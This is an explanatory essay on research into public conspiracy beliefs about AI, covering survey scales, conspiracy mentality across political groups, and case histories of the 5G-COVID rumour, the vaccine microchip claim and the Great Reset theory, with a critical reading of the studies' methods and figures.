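Autonomy raised perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it. The effects were small, at about 0.28, 0.24 and 0.11 standard deviations, and the smallest came from the largest sample. Sentience raised perceived harm by about 0.32 standard deviations when it alone was varied, but had no detectable effect in the two experiments that varied both properties. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people who read only about a sentient machine assume it is also autonomous, and that the assumed autonomy is what worries them.

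None of the statements in these experiments involved a plot, so they measured beliefs about risk. Autonomy, which makes people readier to suspect a conspiracy in Zhao's studies, therefore also makes them readier to expect harm without a conspiracy. But describing Corion as autonomous never increased support for banning advanced AI development, even though people who expected more harm were generally more likely to support a ban.

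### A questionnaire for AI conspiracy beliefs

Zhao and colleagues wrote their own short list of statements. Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Future*, set out to build a standard questionnaire that others could reuse, the AI Conspiracy Beliefs Scale. They collected conspiracy theories about AI from social networks, reviewed studies of people's concerns about AI, and wrote 49 statements. They then dropped five on the advice of experts in Turkish and in measurement.

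In May and June 2024, 788 volunteers in Turkey answered the remaining statements through a link shared on forums, Facebook and WhatsApp. Their mean age was 25, and about half were university students. The researchers randomly split them into two groups. They ran a factor analysis, a method that finds sets of statements people tend to answer alike, on the first group's answers and removed statements that fit no set clearly or fit more than one. They then checked that the same structure held in the second group.

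Thirty statements survived, in five parts:

- global control (8 statements)
- disinformation (5)
- human labour and human intelligence (7)
- arms rivalry and world peace (5)
- interpersonal relationships and social influence (5)

People answered from 1, strong disagreement, to 5, strong agreement. High scorers also tended to be anxious about AI. Scores correlated at .65 with fear of losing jobs to AI, and at .62 and .56 with two other kinds of AI anxiety, one of which includes a fear of humanlike machines. The correlations were lower with general conspiracy belief (.51), measured with a five-item questionnaire about such things as governments hiding evidence of aliens, and with anomie (.38), a sense that ordinary life keeps getting worse. Women scored slightly higher than men, and people with graduate education scored higher than people who had finished only high school (3.75 versus 3.51).

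The education result is odd for a measure of conspiracy belief, because *Attitudes towards AI* (Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people with less education were more susceptible to such beliefs. The result would make more sense if the scale partly measured how much people have heard about the dangers of AI. The differences between education groups were small enough to be due to chance on the global control part of the scale, which, judging by its title, is the closest to describing a plot.

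The young Turkish volunteers averaged about 3.7 on the whole scale, on the agreeing side of the middle. They averaged about 4.0 on both arms rivalry and relationships, but only about 3.4 on global control. Many of them probably think that AI will feed an arms race and come between people, but are less sure that anyone is using it to run the world. That is more likely than the literal reading of the scores, which is that the typical volunteer believes in AI conspiracy theories. The volunteers also chose to click on a survey about AI, so their averages don't describe Turkey as a whole.

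### Conspiracy mentality and attitudes to AI

A researcher can avoid this difficulty by measuring conspiracy belief without mentioning AI. Bruder, Haffke and colleagues (2013) introduced one such measure, the Conspiracy Mentality Questionnaire, in *Measuring Individual Differences in Generic Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Across Cultures*. Its five statements are about politics and society in general, for example that seemingly unconnected events often result from secret activities.

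Stein and colleagues gave 298 Americans a measure of conspiracy mentality and twelve questions about how they thought and felt about AI and whether they would want to use it. People with a stronger conspiracy mentality tended to like AI less (a correlation of −.22), and the link was just as strong after adjusting for age, gender and eight other personality traits. Conspiracy mentality explained 4% of the differences in attitude beyond what those other traits explained.

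This link is real but weak, so knowing that someone dislikes AI gives only a slight hint about whether they believe in conspiracies. If both measures follow a bell curve, then among the half of people who like AI less, about 57% would have an above-average conspiracy mentality.

Stein and colleagues attribute the link to trust. Agreeable people, who tend to trust others, liked AI more, and people who suspect those in power liked it less. Few people can inspect an AI system, so it makes sense that their opinion of it depends partly on what they think of the people who build it. Stein and colleagues also warn that objections to AI "are not necessarily unjustified" and want public education to cover risks as well as benefits. Their questionnaire measured how much people like AI, and a person can enjoy using AI and still think it dangerous, so the study doesn't show how conspiracy mentality relates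 to belief in any particular claim about AI risk.

### Where the questionnaires overlap with risk claims

Lin and colleagues wrote the statement "AI systems will surpass human intelligence and eventually become capable of ruling humans" for their scale. Some AI researchers give much the same warning. Like the statement that AI systems may escape human control, it is a risk claim because it involves no secret plotters. Their statement that a handful of people will be the power behind a world order controlled by AI is much closer to a conspiracy theory.

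Lin and colleagues describe a conspiracy theory as a belief in a secret and harmful plan. They also cite researchers who think that AI able to do any intellectual task a human can is achievable, and others who stress that it could outperform people. They seem to include such statements because they regard fear as the source of the theories. They write that worries about jobs, about weapons in dangerous hands and about the destruction of the human species have turned into conspiracy theories. The theories may arise that way, but a questionnaire then has to separate the worry from the conspiracy theory, or it will count people who only worry as believers.

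Zhao's statements have a milder form of the same problem. Governments and companies use software to monitor people, sometimes openly, and Stein and colleagues cite the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy misused Facebook users' data, as a well-documented case. People who agree that governments and companies use AI to monitor people constantly, at the expense of privacy, may be exaggerating, but they need not believe in a secret plan. The statement that AI deliberately collects information to control humanity is different because it attributes a harmful intention to the AI. VU Amsterdam's *A sense of threat fuels belief in conspiracy theories* (2026) reports that Zhao also found that people who believe more strongly in conspiracy theories are more likely to attribute intentions and feelings to AI. They can see an AI as a plotter in much the same way as a person, which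 is some justification for putting both kinds of statement in one questionnaire.

Zhao and colleagues went further and merged belief in plots by people and belief in plots by AI into a single score, for statistical reasons. In Study 1, the two beliefs had a correlation of .78, and in a factor analysis the answers formed one set rather than two. All ten statements fitted that set reasonably well. Two of three indicators of overall fit were good, but the third was .135, and Lin and colleagues, for example, require a value below .08.

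A correlation of .78 is high, but some people could still hold one belief without the other. If scores follow a bell curve, as assumed before, a little over a fifth of people would be above average on one kind of statement and below average on the other. About half of those, or one participant in ten, would be relatively worried about AI itself and relatively unworried about human plotters. Someone who worries about losing control of AI, and thinks its makers are careless but honest, probably belongs in that group. On the merged score, such a person looks like a moderate believer in conspiracies.

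The correlation also doesn't show why the answers go together. People with a strong conspiracy mentality may suspect both humans and machines, people who dislike AI may agree with anything bad about it, and some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. Zhao and colleagues did not measure conspiracy mentality, which they name as a limitation, so their data can't separate these explanations. The merged results also don't show whether autonomy makes people suspect human plotters or only think that AI could take over. The belief that AI could take over would be a fairly direct inference from reading that a system needs no instructions.

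All this undermines the use of these scores to claim that worry about AI is conspiracist. When a questionnaire counts worries as conspiracy beliefs, worried people will score high on it by construction, and its scores will correlate with AI anxiety partly because both measure worry. Even if people who agree with a warning about AI also agree with a conspiracy theory, that does not make the warning a conspiracy theory.

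Still, people who believe conspiracy theories, such as those about hidden aliens, probably do worry more about AI across the board. General conspiracy belief had a correlation of .44 with the global control part of Lin's scale and .46 with the arms rivalry part. If only the plot-like statements attracted people with conspiratorial views, the correlation with global control should have been clearly higher. Stein's study, which used cleaner measures, also supports a general tendency to worry more about AI, but the tendency it found was weak.

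Survey statements can mention secrecy outright. Lin's five-item measure is based on the 15-item Generic Conspiracist Beliefs Scale, which includes the statement that a small, secret group makes all major world decisions (*Evaluating the psychometric properties of the Generic Conspiracist Beliefs Scale*). Researchers could write a similar statement about AI, pair it with one that describes the same harm without a plotter, and score the two separately.

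### Conspiracy mentality on the left and right

These studies also don't show which party's supporters are more likely to believe conspiracy theories about AI. Zhao and colleagues recorded political orientation only to adjust for it, while Lin and colleagues compared people by sex and education. Researchers have done much more work on how conspiracy mentality in general varies across the political spectrum.

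Imhoff, Zimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Conspiracy mentality and political orientation across 26 countries*, analysed answers from 104,253 people. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether conspiracy mentality rises steadily from left to right or is high at both ends. Both patterns fit into one equation:

conspiracy mentality = a + b × position + c × position²

where position runs from negative numbers on the left through 0 in the centre to positive numbers on the right. If b is positive, the right scores higher than the left. If c is positive, both extremes score higher than the centre. The researchers found evidence of both across the whole data set, so conspiracy mentality was high on the extreme left and higher still on the extreme right. But the effects were small and differed a good deal between countries.

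Supporters of opposition parties also had a stronger conspiracy mentality than supporters of parties in power. This explained some of the pattern at the extremes, since extreme parties seldom govern, but Imhoff and colleagues still found the curve after accounting for it. In a University of Mainz press release, *Conspiracy mentality around the globe* (2022), they warn that losing an election may make people suspicious, or suspicious people may be drawn to parties that lose.

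In the United States, however, Enders, Farhart and colleagues (2022) found no systematic difference between left and right in belief in particular conspiracy theories or in the general tendency to believe them. Their paper, *Are Republicans and Conservatives More Likely to Believe Conspiracy Theories?*, used 20 surveys conducted between 2012 and 2021, with 37,776 respondents in total. Which side believed more depended on the political situation and the theories that researchers asked about. For instance, Republicans would probably be more likely to believe theories about Barack Obama's birthplace, and Democrats theories that George W. Bush was involved in the September 11 attacks. According to PsyPost's *Republicans and Democrats are equally susceptible to conspiracy theories, study finds* (2022), the links with the right that the study did find were tiny and came largely from 2016 data.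 Joseph Uscinski, one of the researchers, added that the pattern could change as the membership of political groups changes.

The two findings conflict less than they seem. Most voters are not at the extremes, so two large parties can have similar averages even if people on the far right are unusually suspicious. Other American results are harder to reconcile with those of Enders and colleagues. *Electoral fortunes reverse, mindsets do not*, a 2018 study, used the same five-item questionnaire as Stein and colleagues and found a stronger conspiracy mentality among people who took conservative positions on issues such as the death penalty and abortion. Republicans held the presidency at the time, so being out of power can't explain it. The disagreement may come partly from how each team measured politics, because a person's views on 29 issues are not the same as the party or label they choose.

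More recently, *The MAGA movement and political violence in 2024*, based on a national survey, reported that 40% of MAGA Republicans strongly agreed that some organisation deliberately spreads certain diseases and conceals it, compared with 10% of people who were neither Republicans nor MAGA supporters. But this comparison leaves out Republicans who don't identify with MAGA, and since the pandemic, people on the right are more likely to agree with a question about disease than with most other conspiracy questions. The survey was also taken while a Democrat was president. If being out of power matters as much as Imhoff's results suggest, Democrats should have become more receptive to conspiracy theories since January 2025, possibly including theories about AI companies close to the administration.

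Conspiracy mentality can't explain much of the party gap on AI in any case. Suppose, for the sake of the calculation, that conservatism and conspiracy mentality had a correlation as high as .3 in the United States. With Stein's −.22 between conspiracy mentality and liking AI, the expected correlation between conservatism and liking AI by this route would be

0.3 × (−0.22) ≈ −0.07

which is close to nothing. It also points the wrong way, since it would make conservatives slightly more hostile to AI, while in the polls of autumn 2026 Democrats were the more negative party.

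## 5G masts and vaccine microchips, 2020 and 2021

Conspiracy theories about AI are too new for anyone to have followed one from its first appearance to its decline, but researchers did follow an earlier rumour that 5G radio signals caused COVID-19 or made it worse. Companies were launching 5G, the fifth generation of mobile phone networks, just as the pandemic began. The rumour was a claim about risk, and a false one, because radio waves can't create or carry a virus. It became a conspiracy theory when people added that someone was hiding the truth.

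### How the 5G claim spread

*COVID-19 and the 5G Conspiracy Theory* (Ahmed, Vidal-Alaball and colleagues, 2020) cites research that traced the rumour to a Belgian doctor, who linked health worries about 5G to the new virus in January 2020. Few people repeated it at first. *COVID-19 and 5G conspiracy theories*, a study of Twitter, found 38 accounts that hinted at a link between 5G and the virus from 21 to 25 January. Of these, 28 seemed to belong to private individuals and one to a satirical website.

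Big cities tend to get new masts first, and infections spread fastest where people live close together, so a map of masts can look much like a map of cases without one causing the other. Believers pointed to coincidences, for instance that Wuhan had 5G early, or that 5G use and infections had peaked together in Italy.

The rumour spread rapidly on Twitter from the end of January. Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger (2021) used epidemic models to describe its course in *Understanding and countering the spread of conspiracy theories in social networks*. In the simplest epidemic models, infected people infect others until too few uninfected people are left for the outbreak to keep growing.

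By early April the hashtag #5GCoronavirus was trending in Britain, so people could see it even if they followed nobody interested in 5G. Ahmed and colleagues collected 10,140 tweets from 27 March to 4 April and read 233 of them, a tenth of the posts that neither replied to nor mentioned anyone. They found that 34.8% linked 5G to COVID-19, 32.2% denounced or mocked the idea, and 33.0% expressed no view. They didn't count mockery separately from denial. The margin of error is about 6 points, so the three groups were roughly equal in size.

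A third of the posts in Ahmed and colleagues' sample endorsed the theory, and that count leaves out retweets, so it doesn't support their conclusion that only a handful of users genuinely believed it. In *COVID-19 and 5G conspiracy theories*, a computer program sorted 398,190 COVID-19 tweets that mentioned 5G and classed 20,436 as misinformation about a link. Counting retweets, there were 134,732 misinformation posts, or 6.6 for each original tweet, compared with 2.8 for each of the other tweets. If posts with the hashtag were retweeted at similar rates, more than half of those in circulation endorsed the claim.

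Opponents also helped to spread it. A hashtag trends when many people use it, whatever they say about it, so jokes about 5G believers made the topic more visible, which Ahmed and colleagues call the "humor effect". Other users probably added the hashtag to unrelated posts to get attention. The hashtag would have had about a third as many original posts if only believers had used it. Ahmed and colleagues argue that it would then never have trended, which is plausible, but they had no data on how Twitter chose its trends.

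They also ranked users by betweenness centrality, which measures how often a user lies on the shortest chain of replies and mentions between two others:

betweenness of a user = sum, over all pairs of other users, of (shortest chains through this user ÷ all shortest chains between the pair)

The top-ranked user had 432 followers and the second had 12. Donald Trump, with 76 million followers, ranked tenth, and only because other users mentioned him. An account named 5gcoronavirus19, which existed only to promote the rumour, ranked fifth and posted 303 tweets before Twitter closed it. Ahmed and colleagues think removing such accounts faster could have halted the spread, although this one posted only 3% of the tweets they collected.

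Betweenness measures who connects separate conversations rather than who reaches the largest audience, so famous people may still have been important in spreading the claim. This seems to have been the case on Facebook, where Bruns and colleagues, cited in *Detecting nuance in conspiracy discourse*, found celebrities and religious leaders among those spreading it.

On 4 April the British media began reporting arson attacks on 5G masts, and some Twitter users were already urging others to destroy more. Vandals damaged at least 20 masts between 2 and 6 April, according to Ahmed and colleagues, and arsonists also burned a mast serving an emergency hospital in Birmingham. *Detecting nuance in conspiracy discourse* reports at least 80 burned masts in Britain and threats against telecom engineers. News of the first fires may have encouraged later ones, but none of these studies separates the effect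 of the news from that of the tweets.

*COVID-19 Conspiracy Theories Discussion on Twitter* (Erokhin, Yosipof and Komendantova, 2022) compared eight theories in 1.269 million tweets up to November 2021. The 5G theory was among those that peaked early and then declined sharply. Some people may have kept believing it after they stopped posting about it.

### Belief and support for the fires

*Pylons ablaze* (Jolley and Paterson, 2020) surveyed 601 British residents through Prolific on 10 April, six days after the first reports of mast fires. Participants rated their agreement with five statements on a scale from 1 to 7, including one that the truth about 5G and COVID-19 was being kept from the public. They then read a short news report about the fires and rated how justified the fires were and how likely they themselves would be to do something similar.

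Belief had a correlation of .53 with thinking the fires justified and .31 with being willing to take part. But few people believed the theory. The average score was 1.93 for belief, 1.72 for justification and 1.23 for willingness, where 1 was the lowest possible answer. After adjusting for age, education and other differences, each extra point of belief went with 0.44 more points of justification and 0.19 more of willingness. For someone who agreed completely with all five statements, a straight line from the average participant predicts

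justification: 1.72 + 0.44 × (7 − 1.93) ≈ 4.0

willingness: 1.23 + 0.19 × (7 − 1.93) ≈ 2.2

So even someone who fully believed the theory would typically be undecided about whether the fires were justified, and would say they were unlikely to start one themselves.

Jolley and Paterson expected anger to explain the link between belief and support for violence. Anger explained only 0.01 of the 0.44, which was statistically detectable but tiny. They asked how angry people felt at that moment, about anything at all, so they may have missed anger at phone companies. The part explained by anger was largest among the most paranoid participants, who thought others were out to harm them personally, but it was still only about 0.01.

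A single survey can't show that belief in the 5G theory made people approve of the fires. The approval could have come first, or careless participants could have ticked high numbers throughout. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because belief in the theory had almost no correlation with approving of violence in general (.03). Believers probably approved of burning masts because they thought the masts were making people ill. Saying that a fire was justified is very different from lighting one, and the survey didn't measure what anyone had done.

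### Bill Gates and the microchip

Some versions of the 5G rumour already involved vaccines. *Detecting nuance in conspiracy discourse* describes claims, part of a wider story about a global elite, that Bill Gates and others were planning deadly vaccines that 5G would activate. A related claim was that Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft and a major funder of vaccination, wanted to use vaccines to implant people with microchips and track them.

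The vaccine microchip theory probably drew on something Bill Gates had said. Answering questions on Reddit, he predicted "digital certificates" that would show who had recovered, been tested or received a vaccine, as quoted by KnowTechie. Such a certificate is only a record, like a vaccination card on a phone. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with money from Gates's foundation, had also developed a dye that could store a vaccination record under the skin. The dye contains no chip and can't track a person's location. Someone who combined the two ideas would get the idea of a digital record inside the body, and the theory added only tracking and a secret motive.

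According to YouGov, the microchip claim seems to have started in a post that Facebook removed. YouGov and Yahoo News asked 1,640 American adults about it on 20 and 21 May 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available. In YouGov's summary, the claim was that Gates "wants to use a mass vaccination campaign" to implant microchips that would track people with a digital ID. Among Republicans, 44% believed it, and The Star (2020) reports that 26% called it false. Among Democrats, 19% believed it and 52% called it false. That leaves about 30% of each party unsure.

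The claim got new publicity in June 2021, when Sherri Tenpenny, a prominent opponent of vaccines, told Ohio legislators that the vaccines make people magnetic, as Vice reports. In a YouGov and Economist poll the next month, 20% of adults thought it true that "the U.S. government is using" the vaccine "to microchip the population", according to The Week's *51 percent of unvaccinated individuals think the COVID-19 vaccine contains a microchip*. Must Read Alaska's *Conspiracy polling* puts the share at 29% among Trump voters and 8% among Biden voters. The New Civil Rights Movement's *Three in 10 Trump Voters* puts it at about three in ten among Republicans, but the site is openly partisan and the article reverses another of the poll's results.

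The Republican figure was lower in 2021 than in 2020, but the fall isn't a reliable measure of how many Republicans changed their minds, because the questions differed. The 2020 question was about whether Gates had a plan, and the 2021 question was about whether the government, by then under Biden, was already carrying one out.

### Why the polls may overstate belief

FlowingData's *Based on poll, a lot of people think Bill Gates is plotting* (2020) reacted to the first YouGov poll by asking for a study to show that internet polls are "crazy". There are good reasons to doubt that more than a quarter of American adults really believed in the plot. Some people guess, misread the question or answer as a joke, and such errors inflate rare beliefs. Suppose 5% of people believe a claim, and one in twenty of both believers and non-believers gives the wrong answer. The poll will then report

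0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%

which is nearly double the true figure. The errors don't cancel out, because there are far more non-believers to make them.

Errors on that scale are too small to explain the 44%. Many Republicans may have used the question to express dislike or distrust of Gates, without believing in the microchips. Democrats may have done something similar in the same poll, where 73% of them said they believed that Trump had called the coronavirus a hoax. YouGov traces that claim to a misleadingly edited video. People in both parties were more willing to believe something bad about someone they saw as being on the other side.

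The answer options also affect how many people say they believe the microchip claim. Miami Herald's *1 in 5 Americans believes microchips are hidden in COVID vaccines* breaks down the 20% in July 2021 into 5% who said "definitely true" and 15% who said "probably true". Someone who distrusts the government but has never thought about the claim may well choose "probably true". The following winter, a COVID States Project survey offered only "true", "false" and "not sure" (Medical Xpress, 2022), and 5% of the 18,782 Americans surveyed believed the claim (Advisory Board, 2022). Many who would have said "probably true" may have chosen "not sure" instead, although some may also have stopped believing the claim in the meantime.

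The table compares the main surveys. In its November row, the 21% combines people who said "true" with those who were unsure.

| Date | Claim | True | Not sure | False | Source |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| May 2020 | Gates wants to use vaccination to implant tracking chips | 28% | 32% | 40% | FlowingData |
| June 2021 | The vaccine developed with Gates's support contains tracking chips | 11% | 14% | 75% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
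| July 2021 | The government is using the vaccine to microchip people | 20% | 14% | 66% | The Week |
| November 2021 | Gates supported a vaccine containing tracking chips | 21% combined | | 79% | Medical Xpress |
| Winter 2021–22 | The vaccines contain tracking chips | 5% | not given | not given | Advisory Board |

The June and July 2021 results differ by 9 points, which is too much to be due to chance. The questions named different culprits. YouGov uses a panel of volunteers, who may be more likely to click through a survey carelessly or answer for fun.

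The answers of vaccinated people in the July poll are also hard to take literally. The Week reports that 9% of the fully vaccinated thought the government was probably or definitely using the vaccine to microchip people. If six in ten adults were fully vaccinated, this group accounts for about 5 of the 20 percentage points in the overall result. A few may have been vaccinated under pressure from an employer, but it seems unlikely that so many people knowingly accepted a government tracking device.

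Other people clearly meant what they said. In the same poll, 51% of those who refused the vaccine believed the claim. Some may have refused because they believed it, while others may have refused first and then agreed with anything bad said about the vaccine. According to Axios' *Many Americans knowingly disagree with scientists about COVID vaccines* (2022), a third of those who believed false claims about the vaccines in the COVID States survey knew that scientists disagreed with them. This third were probably not just guessing. A pollster could estimate how many people agree carelessly by including an invented claim that nobody can have heard before.

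### Whether the beliefs lasted

Belief in vaccine microchips seems to have weakened during 2021. Medical Xpress (2021) reports that the share of respondents who rejected the claim in Annenberg's surveys rose from 71% in April to 79% in November. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Public Trust in CDC, FDA, and Fauci Holds Steady, Survey Shows* reports 75% in June. By then, 70% of respondents had received a COVID-19 vaccine, without any sign of a chip, and most of the others probably knew people who had been vaccinated.

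Other false beliefs about the vaccines grew. Axios' *More Americans embrace COVID vax untruths* (2024) reports that the share who thought COVID-19 vaccines change people's DNA rose from 8% in April 2021 to 15% in 2024. This claim is harder to check from experience than the microchip story and doesn't involve a secret plot, so it could also appeal to people who reject that story. It also concerns how mRNA vaccines work, by giving cells temporary instructions to make a protein that trains the immune system. This later became a partisan issue.

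The size of this group depends on how certain people have to be before a pollster counts them. KFF's *Americans May Be Smarter About Vaccines Than You Think* reports that 3% to 8% of adults believed each of four vaccine myths, including the one about DNA. These low figures probably count only people who were sure. *Few firm beliefs and low trust* (Tahir, 2023) describes an earlier KFF poll in which few people firmly believed common false health claims, but many didn't firmly reject them. CIDRAP's *New US poll identifies large ‘malleable middle’ on vaccine misinformation* (2026) reports much the same pattern.

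## The Great Reset and the fear of transhumanism

The vaccine microchip is also part of a much larger conspiracy theory, in which a global elite uses AI, gene technology, digital money and vaccines for a single plan. The plan's usual name, the Great Reset, comes from the World Economic Forum, a Swiss organisation that gathers business and political leaders at Davos each winter. The Forum published its own explanation of the term.

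### What the Forum published and what opponents made of it

On 3 June 2020 Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum, and the then Prince of Wales announced the Great Reset as the theme for a summit in January 2021 (World Economic Forum, *The Great Reset*, 2020). *Now is the time for a 'great reset'* (Schwab, 2020) divides the agenda into three parts. Governments would steer markets towards fairer outcomes, for instance by changing wealth taxes and ending fossil-fuel subsidies. Investment would go to shared goals such as greener cities. New technology would serve the public good, especially in health. Schwab is vaguest about technology: he mentions vaccines, testing centres and ways of tracing infections, and asks readers to imagine similar efforts in every industry. He doesn't mention digital money, implants or changes to human genes.

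Much of this is ordinary centre-left policy with a large role for companies, but Schwab made it sound revolutionary. He wanted the world to "revamp all aspects of our societies and economies", said that every country must take part, and called the pandemic a "rare but narrow window of opportunity". He had no power to force any country to take part, but the World Economic Forum's *Klaus Schwab and Prince Charles on why we need a Great Reset* (2020) names the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, Microsoft, Mastercard and BP among those who welcomed the idea. Anyone who already distrusted big institutions could see that support as a reason for suspicion.

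Some opponents objected to what Schwab had actually written. In the conservative magazine National Review, *A Useful Pandemic* (Stuttaford, 2020) called the Forum's wording a small classic of "soft authoritarianism" and accused it of using COVID-19 to revive bad ideas. Readers can check this political criticism against the published text. *The Great Reset and the Cultural Boundaries of Conspiracy Theory* (Christensen and Au, 2023) describes the conspiracy theory as the claim that global elites manipulated the course of the pandemic to impose economic and social control. Schwab's article shows only that he wanted to use a crisis that had already begun, as politicians and campaigners often do.

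Although her own "shock doctrine" is about how the powerful exploit disasters, the writer Naomi Klein complains in The Intercept's *The Great Reset Conspiracy Smoothie* (2020) that the theory blends fair criticism with fantasies about vaccines. She also points out that its believers claim to expose something nobody had tried to hide.

The theory appeared on Twitter, YouTube and platforms popular with extremists, and several conservative pundits took it up, according to ADL's *The Great Reset Conspiracy Flourishes Amid Continued Pandemic*. Fortune's *Davos conspiracy theories hit the mainstream* (2023) reports that speakers on Fox News used the phrase about 20 times in 2020, 30 times in 2021 and more than 60 times in 2022. Even 60 times a year is only about once a week on a 24-hour channel, and some of those speakers may have disliked the Forum's politics without believing the theory. Canadian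 protesters who drove trucks to Ottawa to demand an end to public health measures also used the theory, according to *Conspiracy theory, anti-globalism, and the Freedom Convoy*.

### Harari and the "hackable" human

More than four months before the Forum announced the Great Reset, the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari had supplied one of the theory's best-known phrases at Davos. Harari (2020), in *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, named nuclear war, ecological collapse and technological disruption as the three great threats to humanity. He summed up part of the third in an equation:

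B × C × D = AHH!

B is biological knowledge, C is computing power, D is data, and "AHH!" is the ability to hack humans. By hacking, Harari meant knowing people well enough to predict and manipulate their feelings and decisions. The equation multiplies the three factors, so the result stays small if any one of them is small. That fits Harari's explanation that the Gestapo and the KGB, the Nazi and Soviet secret police, couldn't hack anyone because they didn't understand biology well enough and had too little data and computing power.

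Harari then told his audience that people are now "hackable animals". In a clip that keeps only this line, he sounds as if he is announcing a plan. In the full speech, he goes on to say that the power to hack people could improve healthcare, but that a new Stalin could use it to build the worst totalitarian regime in history. He imagines North Koreans wearing bracelets that reveal whether they are angry while they clap for their leader. He warns the rich people in the room that such a regime would watch them most closely, and says everyone has an interest in preventing it. He proposes global rules on AI and bioengineering, and says explicitly that he doesn't mean a global government.

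At the same meeting, Harari discussed AI with Mark Rutte, then the Dutch prime minister. *The Dynamics of the Right-Wing Critique of the World Economic Forum* (Snurb, 2024), a blogger's notes from an academic conference, reports that the researcher Marc Tuters said this conversation set off new theories about the Forum and about the use of AI to subjugate the world's population. Someone who concludes from Harari that the people at Davos intend to do this has misread him. He said that governments may soon be able to do it, and he spent a good part of his speech arguing that the people at Davos should stop it.

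Even in context, Harari's remarks are open to some objections. He also said that we are no longer "mysterious souls", which a religious listener can reject without suspecting anyone of a plot. And he warned very confidently that some companies and governments would soon be able to hack everybody, but offered little evidence for it.

### The older story about transhumanism

Conspiracy theorists were already combining these technologies years before the pandemic. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind. Around 2014, the transhumanist campaigner Istvan complained in *Transhumanism Has a Conspiracy Theory Problem* that nearly every major conspiracy show and website had attacked transhumanism. He attributed this to belief in the New World Order, a supposed plan by a tiny elite to control, enslave or even eliminate everyone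 else. Believers saw transhumanist technology as a way for the elite to carry out the plan.

His main example was Alex Jones, the American broadcaster who runs Infowars. Jones pointed to the popularity of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who hopes to achieve immortality, as evidence that a technological elite wanted to enslave humanity under a global government. He said that eugenicists had created modern technology, that nanotechnology, robots and brain interfaces were part of the elite's plan, and that the elite was poisoning people so that they couldn't resist. In a 2022 book, Jones told much the same story of a global elite conspiring to enslave humanity, but used the Forum's term "The Great Reset" in the title.

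Jones's remark about eugenics had a factual basis. According to Religion News Service, the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was an outspoken eugenicist. But the word's history doesn't show who makes today's technology or why. Jones also said that the proof could be seen at public meetings and technology conferences. If so, the technology is not secret, and the conspiracy would have to be about a hidden purpose, which these public events are not evidence of.

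Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, regularly covered transhumanism on his political show, War Room, well before he took up AI legislation. The show has its own transhumanism editor, Joe Allen, whose book *Dark Aeon* (2023) is subtitled *Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*. The subtitle comes close to conspiracy framing because a war requires an enemy who means harm, though not necessarily one who acts in secret.

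Some Christians object to transhumanism because they expect the end times. Istvan mentions a radio interview with the filmmaker Tom Horn called "Satan's New Lie: Transhumanism". In the Book of Revelation, a beast forces everyone to take a mark on the right hand or forehead, and nobody can buy or sell without it. A reader who takes this prophecy literally may see an implant as the mark, and digital money as the way to stop people without it from buying food. This gives the reader a reason to connect vaccines with payment systems, which have no technical connection. If one technology turns out not to be the mark, believers can still expect a later one to be. Endtime's *The Great Reset*, published on a site about prophecy, quoted Schwab and the Prince of Wales from the Forum's own press release.

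### How separate rumours become one plan

The broad version of the Great Reset theory fits what the political scientist Michael Barkun calls a superconspiracy. *Conspiracy theory* summarises his classification. Some theories explain a single event, such as an assassination, while others describe one group's drive to dominate a country or the world. A superconspiracy links many such plots in a hierarchy directed by a hidden and immensely powerful force. In the broad Great Reset theory, the global elite gives the orders, and drug companies, central banks and AI companies each carry out their part of the plan.

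Distrust of institutions helps explain why people combine these claims into one theory. Barkun (2015), in *Conspiracy theories as stigmatized knowledge*, argues that people who accept one idea that the authorities reject are likely to accept others, because they think universities, doctors, governments and the media all protect one another. Someone who believes that doctors lie about vaccines has a reason to think that central bankers lie about money. Barkun also describes how a fringe claim gains respectability as people repost it, until a better-known site picks it up. People spreading claims about the Great Reset could start from a respectable source, since the Forum had published the plan. In the Maxwell School's *Barkun Quoted in Daily Beast Article on the Great Reset, Cyber Pandemic* (2022), he remarks that conspiracists generally treat any large international organisation's plan as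 a blueprint for a takeover.

Two studies of Brazilian groups on the messaging service Telegram show these topics being discussed together. *New world order, globalism and QAnon communities on Brazilian Telegram* (2024) counts 2.4 million posts and about 329,000 active users in New World Order groups, and describes these groups as gateways that draw in people who already believe other theories. *Climate change denial and anti-science communities on brazilian Telegram* (2024) finds that groups that deny climate change often associate climate with terms such as "world agenda" and "digital currency". But topics can appear together in a group because different members bring them up, so these results don't show how many people believe in the single plan.

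Joining rumours together ought to make people less confident, because the whole story is true only if every part is. If four parts each had an even chance of being true and were independent of one another, the chance of all four would be

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6%

A believer could fairly reply that the parts aren't independent, since a single plan would produce them all. If so, the failure of one part counts against the plan and therefore against the other parts. People who stopped believing in vaccine microchips during 2021 should also have become less suspicious of digital money. In the Southern Poverty Law Center interview *Seeing Evil*, Barkun explains why that may not happen. Evidence may persuade someone who believes a theory about one event, but believers in a plot that controls world politics tend to count whoever presents the evidence among the plotters, as Keeley describes.

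### Movements that join left and right

In early 2021, William Callison and Quinn Slobodian proposed the term "diagonalism" in Boston Review for movements like those against pandemic restrictions. People in these movements reject the labels left and right, distrust parliamentary politics, and often combine spiritual ideas with a strong attachment to individual liberty. The most extreme think all power is conspiracy. The term comes from Querdenken, a German protest movement whose name means something like "thinking outside the box".

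Sociologists at the University of Basel surveyed such protesters in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. At the previous election, 23% had voted for the Greens, 18% for the Left Party and 15% for the right-wing Alternative for Germany. Most accepted climate science and showed no particular hostility to foreigners or Muslims, but nearly two thirds believed that the Gates Foundation wanted to force vaccination on the whole world. Few planned to vote the same way again, and an overwhelming majority intended to vote for far-right parties or new parties from the movement itself. For many, the mixture of left and right may therefore have been temporary as they moved to the right. Callison and Slobodian say that these movements generally lean right.

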